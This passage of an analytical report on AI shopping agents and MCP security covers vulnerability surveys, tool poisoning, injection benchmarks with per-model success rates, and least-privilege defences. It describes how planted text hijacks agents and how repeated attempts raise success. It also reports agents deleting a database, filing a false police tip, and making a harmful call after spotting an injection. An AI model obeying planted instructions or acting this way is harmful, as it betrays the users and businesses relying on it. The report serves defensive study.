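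These complaints are about identity, data and permission, not about agents buying too much, so Amazon's dispute fits API6 only loosely. But it exposes a difficulty with the category, because the business alone decides which flows are sensitive and what counts as harm. A shop can have both security and commercial reasons for the same ban. International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) notes that Amazon wants shoppers to use its own agent. The kitchenware chain Williams Sonoma has also banned outside agents and kept its own, according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026).

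Amazon has been on the other side of the argument too. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes the case of Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon. Burzio noticed orders from odd email addresses and found that Amazon had copied the shop's listings and was buying on behalf of its own customers. Burzio welcomed the extra sales until people began to complain about mismatches in the listings Amazon's AI tool had generated.

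Other companies let agents in. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reported that Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, welcomed Muse. Walmart announced on 21 October that it would admit outside agents, each with its own profile in the customer's account and a spending limit that the customer sets. The separate profile should let Walmart tell the agent's purchases from the customer's without guessing from their speed. The spending limit protects the customer's money but not the stock, since five hundred agents could each stay within their limits and still buy all the teapots.

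### Text that a model obeys

OWASP's API list has no category for text that a program obeys as an instruction. The closest is API10, which covers programs that place too much trust in data from third-party services. *MCP-38* describes a flaw that fits API10 well, CVE-2025-6514 in the mcp-remote client. A malicious server could send the client an address that made the user's computer run commands, because the client trusted the address without checking it.

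The GitHub demonstration is different because the data was valid. A GitHub issue is supposed to contain whatever a member of the public wrote, and the planted issue would have passed any check on its length, format or source. It did harm only because a model read it and followed the instructions in it.

OWASP's 2023 list dropped the separate injection category that the 2019 list had. Keeping it would not have addressed prompt injection, because the standard fix for SQL injection doesn't work on a language model.

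Other cases fit none of OWASP's API categories because the service worked correctly. The Philadelphia police site, for example, had no basis for rejecting Claude's false tip, so improving its API would not have addressed the cause.

### Four newer lists

OWASP has since added lists that cover more of these attacks. The Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025) applies to any product built on a large language model and includes prompt injection (LLM01) and excessive agency (LLM06). The Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026) applies to AI systems that take actions. Its agent goal hijack category (ASI01) covers planted text that changes an agent's goal, and its identity and privilege abuse category (ASI03) includes confused deputies.

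The MCP Top 10 is narrower still and gives tool poisoning its own entry (MCP03). It was still in beta on OWASP's project page in November 2026, so its categories could change. The page's introduction lists "model misbinding" and "covert channel abuse" among the risks covered, but neither appears in the ten titles.

The Business Logic Abuse Top 10 (2025) sorts abuse by the kind of rule that fails, such as a limit on repeated actions or a required step in a workflow. It is not about language models. Wallarm lists refund replay, in which the shop refunds the same order twice, under the first category, action limit overrun (BLA1).

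The lists overlap a good deal, as a few failures show when placed in each by its category names and short descriptions:

| Failure | API | LLM | Agentic | MCP (beta) | Business logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's post redirects the agent | API10, in part | LLM01 | ASI01 | MCP06 | None |
| A tool's description turns malicious after approval | None | LLM03 | ASI04 | MCP03 | None |
| The agent refunds a stranger's order | API1 | LLM06 | ASI03 | MCP07 | BLA9 |
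| The agent refunds one order twice | API6, in part | LLM06 | ASI02 | None | BLA1 |
| The agent repeats paid calls without end | API4 | LLM10 | ASI08 | None | BLA4 |
| A developer runs an unapproved MCP server | API9 | LLM03, in part | ASI04, in part | MCP09 | BLA10, in part |

A refund on a stranger's order has five labels, but a single check on who owns the order would fix it. A company that worked through the five lists separately could easily record it as five risks. Excessive agency (LLM06) covers both refund failures, although they need different fixes. An ownership check would not stop a second refund to the right customer. API1 and BLA1 are more useful than LLM06 to a developer deciding what to build because they name the missing check.

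### Wallarm's part in the business-logic list

Wallarm describes its chief executive, Ivan Novikov, as a key contributor to the business-logic list, and says each of the ten categories corresponds to something its product protects against. This connection, which the company discloses, doesn't make the categories wrong. But a vendor benefits when businesses see a familiar weakness as a new kind of threat, so claims of novelty deserve some scrutiny.

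Novikov argues that business-logic attacks don't fit existing taxonomies. Wallarm's main example is a group of flaws found in September 2025 at the company that owns Burger King, which let attackers create login tokens without proper checks and raise themselves from customer to administrator. OWASP's API2 and API5 already cover these flaws, and Wallarm itself files both under broken access control (BLA9). Wallarm's list adds more in its categories for attacks that exploit order and repetition, such as shipping before payment or running several requests at once to skip a step. An API check that examines one request at a time can easily miss these attacks.

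### The MCP-38 mapping

*MCP-38* is more detailed and divides threats to MCP systems into 38 categories. It examines what an attacker could control in each part of the protocol, compares the results with existing frameworks, and keeps only threats that someone has demonstrated in a laboratory or in real use. It then groups those threats by the kind of countermeasure each one needs.

The numbers in *MCP-38* are easy to confuse with those in OWASP's MCP list. MCP03 in OWASP's list is tool poisoning, while MCP-03 in *MCP-38* is replay attacks and session hijacking. A security report that mentions either number needs to name the list.

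*MCP-38* maps its threats to OWASP's LLM and agentic lists, but not to the API list. The mapping shows how broad OWASP's categories are. Ten of the 38 threats fall under supply chain vulnerabilities (LLM03) and eight under excessive agency. Direct and indirect prompt injection share LLM01, but *MCP-38* separates them because they need different methods of detection. At the shop, for example, a filter on customers' messages would not catch an instruction in a delivery note. Confused deputies fall under excessive agency in the LLM list and under both tool misuse (ASI02) and identity abuse (ASI03) in the agentic list.

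The mapping is less reliable about which threats are new. *MCP-38* names three threats with no OWASP equivalent, including the rug pull, yet its own table assigns all three to OWASP categories. The text also places the rug pull in several agentic categories, while the table lists it only under supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04). The table seems more accurate, since a rug pull amounts to a supplier changing a product after the customer has approved it.

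The figures for security tools in *MCP-38* also need careful reading. The paper compared five scanners and proxies with its 38 threat categories and concluded that together they cover at most 18. However, its lists for the individual tools include only ten distinct categories. By either count, the five tools leave most of the threats unaddressed, including indirect prompt injection.

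## How common are these flaws in deployed systems?

Public surveys can't show how often agents break business rules. To find out whether a shop's refund tool pays the wrong customer, a researcher would need to know the shop's refund rule and have permission to test its systems. Researchers have instead surveyed MCP servers whose code or network address is public, and have mostly looked for ordinary software flaws such as a missing login.

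Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) is a census of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All* describes how the security company Trend Micro used AI agents to search code on GitHub. Padilla sent test requests to live servers for *Exposed by Design* (2026), while Sohail only connected to them and asked for their tools for *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026). Blanco's *1.384 herramientas MCP analizadas* (2026) reports an October count of individual tools by what they can do. The table also includes two academic scans from 2025, one by Hasan and colleagues and one by Li and Gao, based on Kraishan's summaries.

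| Study | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers, all those in the official registry with retrievable code on GitHub | Risky patterns in the code, including a missing login | 15.2% had a match and 11.1% a serious one |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 open-source projects on GitHub | Flaws that a person confirmed as exploitable, excluding a missing login | 93 of 2,287 randomly chosen candidates |
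| Padilla | 414 live servers, found through eleven public sources in July 2026 | Weaknesses serious enough to report to the developer | 68 |
| Sohail | 179 addresses from two registries | Signs of tool poisoning, according to an automated scanner | None on the 7 servers it could scan |
| Blanco | 1,384 tools on 28 open-source Python servers | Tools that both read outside content and take actions | 59 tools |
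| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | General vulnerabilities found mainly by analysing code without running it | 7.2% of servers |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 entries in six registries | Weaknesses in names, metadata and code patterns | 833 servers |

### A risky pattern and a real flaw

Kraishan's scanner looked for 31 patterns in up to 40 files per project. A match means that the code resembles something dangerous, so Kraishan checked 294 matches by hand and judged 56% of them to be real. The scanner did well on token passthrough, where 33 of 42 matches were real. It did badly on command injection, a flaw that lets a caller run commands on the server, where only 7 of 42 were. Kraishan used these checks to correct the totals:

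corrected share = observed share × share of checked matches that were real

This correction lowers the share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%, and the share with any serious flaw from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%. Most of the remaining flawed servers accept network connections without proper protection, usually because a developer kept an unsafe default setting. Kraishan judged the matches alone, so the corrections are rough, but they show how far off an unchecked scan can be. Kraishan suggests that the 7.2% from Hasan and colleagues and the 833 servers from Li and Gao may reflect the scanners' settings as much as differences between the servers.

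Oliveira and Fiser had an even higher rate of false alarms. Their first AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers then drew a random sample of 2,287, which another model narrowed to 438. They confirmed 93 of these as exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample.

They then applied that 4.1% to all 19,000 projects and estimated that about 770 were vulnerable. This looks like a mistake, because 4.1% is a share of suspected flaws, and a project can have several or none. Applying it to the 15,000 suspected flaws gives about 610 real ones, in at most 610 projects. The true number could be higher, since nobody checked the 1,849 candidates that the last model rejected.

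The results differ most for tool poisoning. Kraishan found no cases in the registry and put the upper limit at 0.027% of servers. Padilla lists 47 affected servers out of 414, or about 11%.

Kraishan's upper limit is probably too low, because the scanner could recover tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 projects it fetched and couldn't check the rest for poisoned descriptions. Using 4,238 in the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.09%, which is still small. The scanner's patterns would also miss disguised instructions. Padilla's category is much broader and includes servers that change a tool's definition between two requests without announcing it, which an honest server might also do.

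Honest tool descriptions can also look malicious. In the analysis that Blanco reports, a scanner marked nine descriptions from AWS, Google, Home Assistant and arXiv servers as suspicious. Some included instructions in capital letters that the model must call another tool first. The analyst read all nine and found them harmless.

### What the October tool count measures

The analyst sorted the 1,384 tools mainly by their names and arguments. A tool counted as reading outside content if, for example, its name included "fetch" or "search", or it took a web address. It counted as acting if its name included a word such as "send" or "delete", or it took an argument such as "command" or "query". The analyst found 239 tools that read outside content and 384 that act, with 59 tools in both groups. On 14 of the 28 servers, an agent would have both abilities available at once.

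These rules are crude. A search tool with an argument called "query" could count as both reading and acting, although it changes nothing. A tool named for issuing refunds, which takes an order number and an amount, might not count as acting. The program also found no tools in three servers because it didn't recognise how they register them.

The combination still matters because the attacks on GitHub and Supabase depended on it. But many useful agents need both abilities, and the count doesn't measure whether an attack would work.

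### Open servers and locked ones

Padilla found that 92% of the servers tested lacked OAuth, while 83% of the 76 servers that Sohail could reach required a login. Readers would get very different impressions of MCP depending on which figure they saw.

Much of the difference comes from how the studies chose servers. Padilla tested only servers that completed MCP's opening exchange and excluded those that returned an authentication error, which removed many of the well-protected servers before the count. Some servers without OAuth also restrict access with API keys or fixed tokens. In the one run where Padilla counted servers that offered tools without any credentials, 106 of 464 (23%) did.

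Sohail's sample, by contrast, is skewed toward servers that require a login. It contains all 29 remote servers then in the official registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial registry that also hosts servers and puts a login in front of them. Of the 56 Smithery servers that Sohail could reach, 53 required a login, compared with 10 of 20 outside Smithery.

Sohail could scan only seven servers for tool poisoning because logins kept researchers out of the others. The scanner rated all seven safe, but that is far too few to estimate how common poisoning is. The study's date is also uncertain. Sohail gives it as June 2025, but the earliest record that Kraishan found in the official registry is from September 2025.

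These figures don't show what an attacker would gain. A weather forecast server may not need a login, while a refund server without one could be a disaster, but both count the same. Many listed servers probably have few or no users. About half of those Kraishan scanned had no GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. Kraishan also cites a 2025 study of six marketplaces by Guo and colleagues, in which more than half of the listed projects were invalid or of little value. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 193 were gone three days later.

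Popular servers also had serious matches, though less often. The rate was 7.5% in the most popular tenth of Kraishan's sample, compared with 11.1% overall.

### Changes after approval

Kraishan also compared successive versions of 8,900 servers. Of these, 370 (4.2%) had moved their network address to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. The protocol does not notify installed clients of such a move. Kraishan assumes that most of the moves were routine, and there is no evidence that any was an attack. But a user who approved the old server could not easily tell a change of hosting company from a takeover.

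The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so its records can't show how often developers change a tool's description after approval.

### Counts of reported vulnerabilities

Public vulnerability records avoid some of these problems because someone has usually examined each flaw. But they are hard to count, partly because "MCP" also stands for other things. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 records and kept the 24 that concerned the protocol, as of February 2026. Most of those 24 were critical or high in severity, and most involved command injection, reading or writing files outside the intended folder, or remote code execution.

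*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) started from almost the same number of records, 116, and kept 35. Adding flaws from GitHub advisories and discussions brought the total to 53 flaws in 45 servers. The study also examined 100 popular servers, but the 35 records came from a separate search that wasn't limited to those 100, so the results don't mean that 45% of popular servers are vulnerable.

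These totals depend on how many people are looking for flaws. A popular server that several companies have audited may have more recorded flaws than a worse one that nobody has examined. The records also contain few flaws in business rules, such as a refund tool that ignores a 30-day limit, because the code is normally private and its owner can fix it without telling anyone. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) comes closer to business logic than most studies. It examines 6,137 server projects for confusion over which caller made a request, the weakness that would let one customer use another's authority.

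### OX Security and the local transport

The largest figures for how common these flaws are come from a dispute over how MCP starts programs. When a server runs on the same computer as the host, the two communicate through a local transport called STDIO. The host starts the server by running a command from its settings. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that MCP's official development kits run any command they are given, so anyone who can change the setting can run any program they choose.

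OX, which sells security software, found several ways for outsiders to do this. Some AI applications let people change the setting through a web page, sometimes without logging in. Text on a malicious website could lead some coding assistants to change it. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that OX's researchers ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. They also submitted a harmless test package to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it without a security review.

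The report's headline figures are much weaker evidence than those six platforms. OX Security explains that the 150 million figure counts downloads of the MCP kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. Download counts overstate use, and most software built with these kits may never take its settings from a stranger.

The 200,000 figure is an estimate. According to VentureBeat, OX found 7,000 servers on public addresses with the STDIO transport active and extrapolated from them to "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances", in OX's words. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, gives the figure as more than 200,000 public servers, which OX did not find. The 7,000 servers are not necessarily all vulnerable either, because a public server that uses STDIO is vulnerable only if an outsider can influence the command it runs.

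OX says it repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the design, and that Anthropic declined because the behaviour was "expected". VentureBeat points out that "expected" is Anthropic's only on-the-record comment, and that the fuller account of its position comes from OX.

The case for Anthropic's position is fairly strong when people set up tools on their own computers. The transport exists to start programs, and someone who can edit its settings can usually run programs on that computer anyway. A ban on certain commands would either stop legitimate servers from starting or move the problem into the programs they start. bdtechtalks reports that LangChain and Microsoft gave OX similar answers. Smimite (2026) adds in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the affected products are host applications and tools for coordinating agents, and that the official Python kit isn't among them.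 Smimite blames applications that pass untrusted input to the kit. Smimite's company publishes its own MCP server, which Smimite found to be unaffected.

The argument is less convincing for a web application that accepts the setting from its visitors, because then the person choosing the command doesn't own the computer. OX argues that thousands of developers each have to prevent this themselves, and that many have already failed. Its research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, told bdtechtalks that the kits could block arbitrary commands by default and let developers enable them with a clearly named option. That would keep the feature, but developers would have to choose it, and its dangerous use would be easy to find in code. Developers in a hurry might still switch the option on without thinking.

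Anthropic added a warning to its security guidance nine days after OX first contacted it in January 2026, but didn't change the design, so fixes have come product by product. OX's list of ten affected products marks three as patched: LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT. SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* credits the research with more than ten patched vulnerabilities, but OX's list doesn't support that figure.

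For a shop, the danger is an ordinary break-in. An attacker who can run programs on the refund server can take its tokens without deceiving the agent. OX's work doesn't help estimate how often agents misuse functions that work as designed.

### What has actually happened

The public cases vary a good deal in how much they prove.

| Strength of evidence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Researchers showed that an attack could work | The attacks through WhatsApp, GitHub and Supabase; OX Security's commands on six live platforms |
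| Developers fixed a flaw, with no known victim | Google's MCP Toolbox; JPMorgan's document server; LiteLLM |
| Attackers released working malicious software, but the damage is unknown | postmark-mcp; SANDWORM_MODE |
| An agent caused confirmed damage or disruption without an attacker | The deleted Replit database; the false tip to the Philadelphia police |

The first row is the easiest to fill because security companies have good reason to publish demonstrations, and new ones keep appearing. For example, AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that could take control when a user asks the agent to check someone else's code for flaws. The attack worked with recent models, but this was a test by researchers.

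"No known victim" in the second row means only that the public accounts don't describe one. Attackers may have used a flaw before it was discovered, and a company that fixed it quickly may not have gone back through its logs.

The third row is the strongest evidence that criminals are interested in agents, but not every malicious file near an agent belongs in it. Google Cloud describes a project configuration file that its analysts linked to a known group of attackers. That file took effect when someone opened the project in a code editor, so it didn't need to deceive a model. A planted instruction file, such as the one Forever Security reported in October 2026, isn't by itself proof that an agent obeyed it or that a business lost anything.

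In the last row, the clearest damage to a customer is the deleted Replit database, and even there the customer recovered the data.

No case in the table is a confirmed theft of money through a business flow. Where attackers had a goal, they mostly sought data or credentials. Even Microsoft's invoice example involves stolen information rather than money. Blanco's article describes a fraudulent $500 refund triggered by text in a support ticket, but Blanco labels the example as invented.

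The closest real case is Anthropic's office shop, which lost money to customers who talked its agent into concessions. But those customers were Anthropic employees taking part in an experiment, so the case is weak evidence of what strangers do to commercial shops.

Real thefts could easily have gone unnoticed or unpublished. If a customer talks an agent into a second refund, the shop's records will show a valid token, a real order and a successful payment. The accounts department may therefore record the loss as ordinary refund fraud and never connect it with AI. Even a shop that finds the cause has little reason to publicise it. Other evidence stays private for better reasons. When the study came out, 49 of the 68 flaws that Padilla reported were still under embargo.

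A shop can look for its own losses without these surveys. It can compare each refund its agent has issued with the order and the written rule, and count the ones a careful employee would have refused.

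## How often do attacks succeed in controlled tests?

Researchers who run their own attacks can count the failures as well as the successes, which isn't possible with public records. They usually build a simulated workplace, give an agent an ordinary job in it, and plant an instruction meant to divert it from that job.

### Building a simulated attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four such workplaces: an office with email and a calendar, a team on Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has invented data, tools that can read or change it, a set of legitimate tasks and a set of goals for an attacker. In the bank, for example, one task is to pay a bill, and one of the attacker's goals is to send as much money as possible to their own account.

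The test pairs every task with every goal in the same workplace. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 cases. The four workplaces have 629 cases in total.

In one of these cases, the agent might open the bill and find the attacker's instruction inside it. The researchers place these instructions only where an outsider could realistically write. When the agent finishes, one short program checks whether it completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Both rely mainly on the final state of the data, such as the account balances. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an instruction that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

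The results give three measures:

benign utility = tasks completed with no attack ÷ all tasks

utility under attack = cases where the agent completes the task and does nothing for the attacker ÷ all cases

attack success rate = cases where the attacker's goal comes about ÷ all cases

The last two need not add up to 100%, since an agent may fail the user without helping the attacker. All three are necessary because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

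AgentDojo's first scores, from 2024, are now out of date. The best models then completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and most models' utility fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in roughly 48% of cases when researchers used their most effective wording, and a small change to that wording halved the rate. The rate was 92% in the Slack workplace, where outsiders controlled much of the text the agent read. One travel goal that required two unrelated harmful actions never succeeded, because the agent often carried out only one.

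More capable models were generally easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because weaker models often accepted the planted instruction but then failed to carry it out.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a later version of the test with over 900 combinations of task and attacker's goal. It also describes running each attacker's goal alone, as if the user had asked for it, to check whether the agent can do it at all. A newer test called AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses, adds longer tasks in settings such as shopping and GitHub. It also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't do well just by ignoring every third-party instruction. The shop's agent can't ignore every delivery note either, because most are legitimate.

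### Poisoned descriptions on real servers

AgentDojo's attacks arrive in the results of tool calls. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, instead tested poisoned tool descriptions, using the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers with a total of 353 tools. For each of 1,348 cases, they added a poisoned tool to a server's list, gave the model a harmless request, and recorded which tool call it asked for. The attack succeeded if the model asked for a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the harmful action.

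MCPTox used real servers but scored only the tool calls that the model requested. It therefore measures whether a model can be misled, and doesn't confirm that any file leaked or any email went to the wrong person.

The average success rate across 20 model configurations was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction. In others, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these as failed attacks, even though the tool's description had clearly influenced the model.

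The most successful attacks left the user's chosen action in place and changed its details. They worked 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.7% and 36.7% for the two types that made the model do something unrelated. At the shop, such an attack might let the refund go ahead but send it to a different account.

Wang and colleagues also tested attack texts from InjecAgent, an earlier test that plants instructions in tool results, by moving them into tool descriptions. Against a small Qwen model, these texts succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, while MCPTox's own attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time with the model's reasoning mode on and 14.0% with it off. A model that resists instructions planted in tool results may therefore still be vulnerable to poisoned descriptions, so a business that relies on a published score needs to know which kind of attack was tested.

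### From a requested call to a confirmed leak

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, by Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace, describes tests that went further by running the tools. The tests were designed to measure how much protection comes from the framework, the library of ready-made code that developers use to connect a model to its tools. They covered 18 models, each with 11 frameworks and with OpenAI's plain programming interface, in 45 attack scenarios, for 9,720 combinations.

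In each run, the agent had a harmless request, a folder containing a fake secret, one honest server and one malicious server. A separate web server stood in for the attacker and logged whatever reached it. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 runs (22.9%), leaving out those that ended in errors or that a framework couldn't support.

That figure combines evidence of different strengths:

| What happened | Cases | Share of all scored cases |
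|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's server | 255 | 2.8% |
| The agent contacted the attacker's server without sending the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent made a harmful call, but nothing reached the attacker's server | 1,371 | 14.9% |

In 1,067 of the cases in the last row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but had no code to pass it on. A real attacker's tool would have kept whatever the agent sent. But 290 of the cases involved only reading the secret file, with no attempt to send it anywhere. The true leak rate in this setup was probably between 2.8% and 22.9%.

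None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for instructions, so news reports, which have tended to describe 22.9% as the success rate without framework defences, are nearly right. Nine of the twelve configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Two others had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects duplicate tool names, which stopped the scenarios that copied a legitimate tool's name, and AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. The last, smolagents, had a higher rate (34.4%), probably because it presents tools to the model as program code.

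Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on exactly what a server supplies. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, and the reply about MCP's development kit cited the host's review of tool calls. Each reply is reasonable for a single component, but together they leave the model to provide most of the defence against these attacks.

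### Differences between models

The models varied far more than the frameworks did:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The figure for Claude Fable 5 excludes about 70 runs that ended in errors, most of them because the provider's content filter blocked the model from answering. Counting all of them as successful attacks would raise the figure to 13.5%, but an attack does not succeed when the filter blocks the answer.

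DeepSeek-R1 had one of the worst results in MCPTox, with a 70.9% attack success rate, but one of the best in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. The two tests used different attacks and scoring, and R1 may also have accepted some attacks but failed to carry them out. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how many ordinary tasks each model could complete without poisoning, so their results can't distinguish a model that resists attacks from one that is bad at using tools.

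The table only partly fits the earlier finding that more capable models are easier to attack. The newest Claude models resisted attacks far better than their predecessors, while Mistral Large 3 did much worse than the older Mistral Large 2. Training against these attacks probably matters more than general ability. But the scenarios came from published techniques, so some models may have done well because they had seen similar attacks in training.

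In four of the ten cases where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the instruction as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

### Does the client matter more than the model?

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a study in which the software around a model explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They tried four tool-poisoning attacks on seven MCP clients, finished applications such as Claude Desktop and Cline. Five of the seven did not check tool definitions for malicious content before passing them to the model, and most had significant security problems.

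The test doesn't support the comparison with models, though. All the clients except Gemini CLI ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the test shows that clients differ but not whether models differ more. The results also don't really conflict with those for frameworks, because a finished application may have a confirmation dialog or its own checks, which a library usually leaves to the developer.

Average attack success rates were almost identical across the nine frameworks, but the rate against Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points depending on the framework. A business therefore has to test the combination of model and framework it plans to use.

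### Results for recent models

GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 came out after the framework study's July 2026 runs. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection in Gray Swan's December tests. The most useful figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the companies' own tests of slightly older models.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. Both rates are per attempt, so they don't show how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than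 Sol.

Attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's June system card. The attacker could adapt its attacks and had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection test by Gray Swan.

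Results from coding tests may not carry over to other work. VentureBeat describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in which all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

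### What repetition does to a low rate

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

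At GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate of 3.77%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 18 attempts. A customer of the shop could make those attempts by placing 18 small orders, each with its own delivery note.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. For Opus 4.6, the measured attack success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached about 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200.

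The main reason is probably that some situations are much easier than others, as with τ-bench's tasks. If an attack always works in one situation out of a hundred and never in the rest, an attacker who picks one situation at random and tries 100 times there still has a 1% chance of success, instead of the 63% in the table.

Shaikh and Montaruli found evidence of this pattern in the framework study. They ran the whole experiment twice and got the same verdict in 93.5% of cases. If every case had carried the same 22.9% risk in each run, the two runs would have agreed in only about 65% of cases.

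This is only partly reassuring for a business, because an attacker who can move between situations will eventually find one where the attack always works, and can then use it on every order. Attackers also learn from failed attempts and improve later ones. In AgentDojo, choosing the most effective of four wordings for each task raised the success rate by about another 10 percentage points. But failed attempts can alert the business, which may block the customer or fix the weakness before the attacker succeeds.

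Tests that use a fixed set of attacks do not measure this adaptation. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails once attackers adjust to it.

### Few tests score broken business rules

Most of these tests don't measure business-logic abuse. Shaikh and Montaruli focused on data theft because a secret that arrives at a server is clear evidence of harm, and they didn't measure unauthorised changes to data. MCPTox covers a wider range of harms, including redirected messages, but it doesn't give the model a company policy to break.

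AgentDojo comes closer to testing business-logic abuse in its simulated bank and travel agency, where an attacker's goals include moving money and booking the most expensive hotel in Paris. But the program checks whether the attacker got the payment or the booking, not whether the agent exceeded a spending limit, skipped an approval or refunded something twice.

The τ-bench tests have the opposite limitation, since they include written policies but no planted instructions. An agent could do well on both kinds of test and still break a refund rule when a stranger leaves a note claiming that a manager has approved an exception.

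No standard test can cover every company's rules, but the shop could adapt AgentDojo's method to its own. It would need a copy of its order system, some planted delivery notes, a simulated customer who keeps asking for a refund, and a program that checks every refund against the rule. The attack success rate would be the share of cases in which the agent paid a refund that the rule forbids.

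## Which least-privilege designs have been shown to work?

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its current task requires. In designs that enforce it, the model proposes a tool call and ordinary code outside the model decides whether the call may run, so a misled model can do no more than that code allows. For a shop whose agent pays forbidden refunds, this is more dependable than switching to a model that resists manipulation better, because even the best models sometimes fail.

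The check has to sit outside the model because attackers adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of defences that work within the model's own stream of text, where attacks went from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than 90% of the time once the attacker adjusted. In the paper's own test of an outside check, fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6%, though over only three runs.

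Five designs, from weakest to strongest against planted text, would work like this in the shop:

| Design | What the code limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools and narrower scopes | The functions and records the agent can reach | The agent has no tool for paying suppliers |
| Short-lived credentials for one task | How long the access lasts, and for whom | A token covers one customer's order for ten minutes |
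| Rules checked at each call | The arguments and circumstances of a call | The refund server refuses a second refund |
| A planner that never reads untrusted data | What can change the agent's plan | A delivery note can't add a refund to the plan |
| Labels on every value | Where each argument came from and who may see it | The agent can't mail one customer's address to another |

None of them can tell whether a customer is lying.

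### Fewer tools and narrower tokens

The simplest measure is to remove tools. If the shop hides the supplier-payment tool that its payment company's server offers, no text can make the agent call it.

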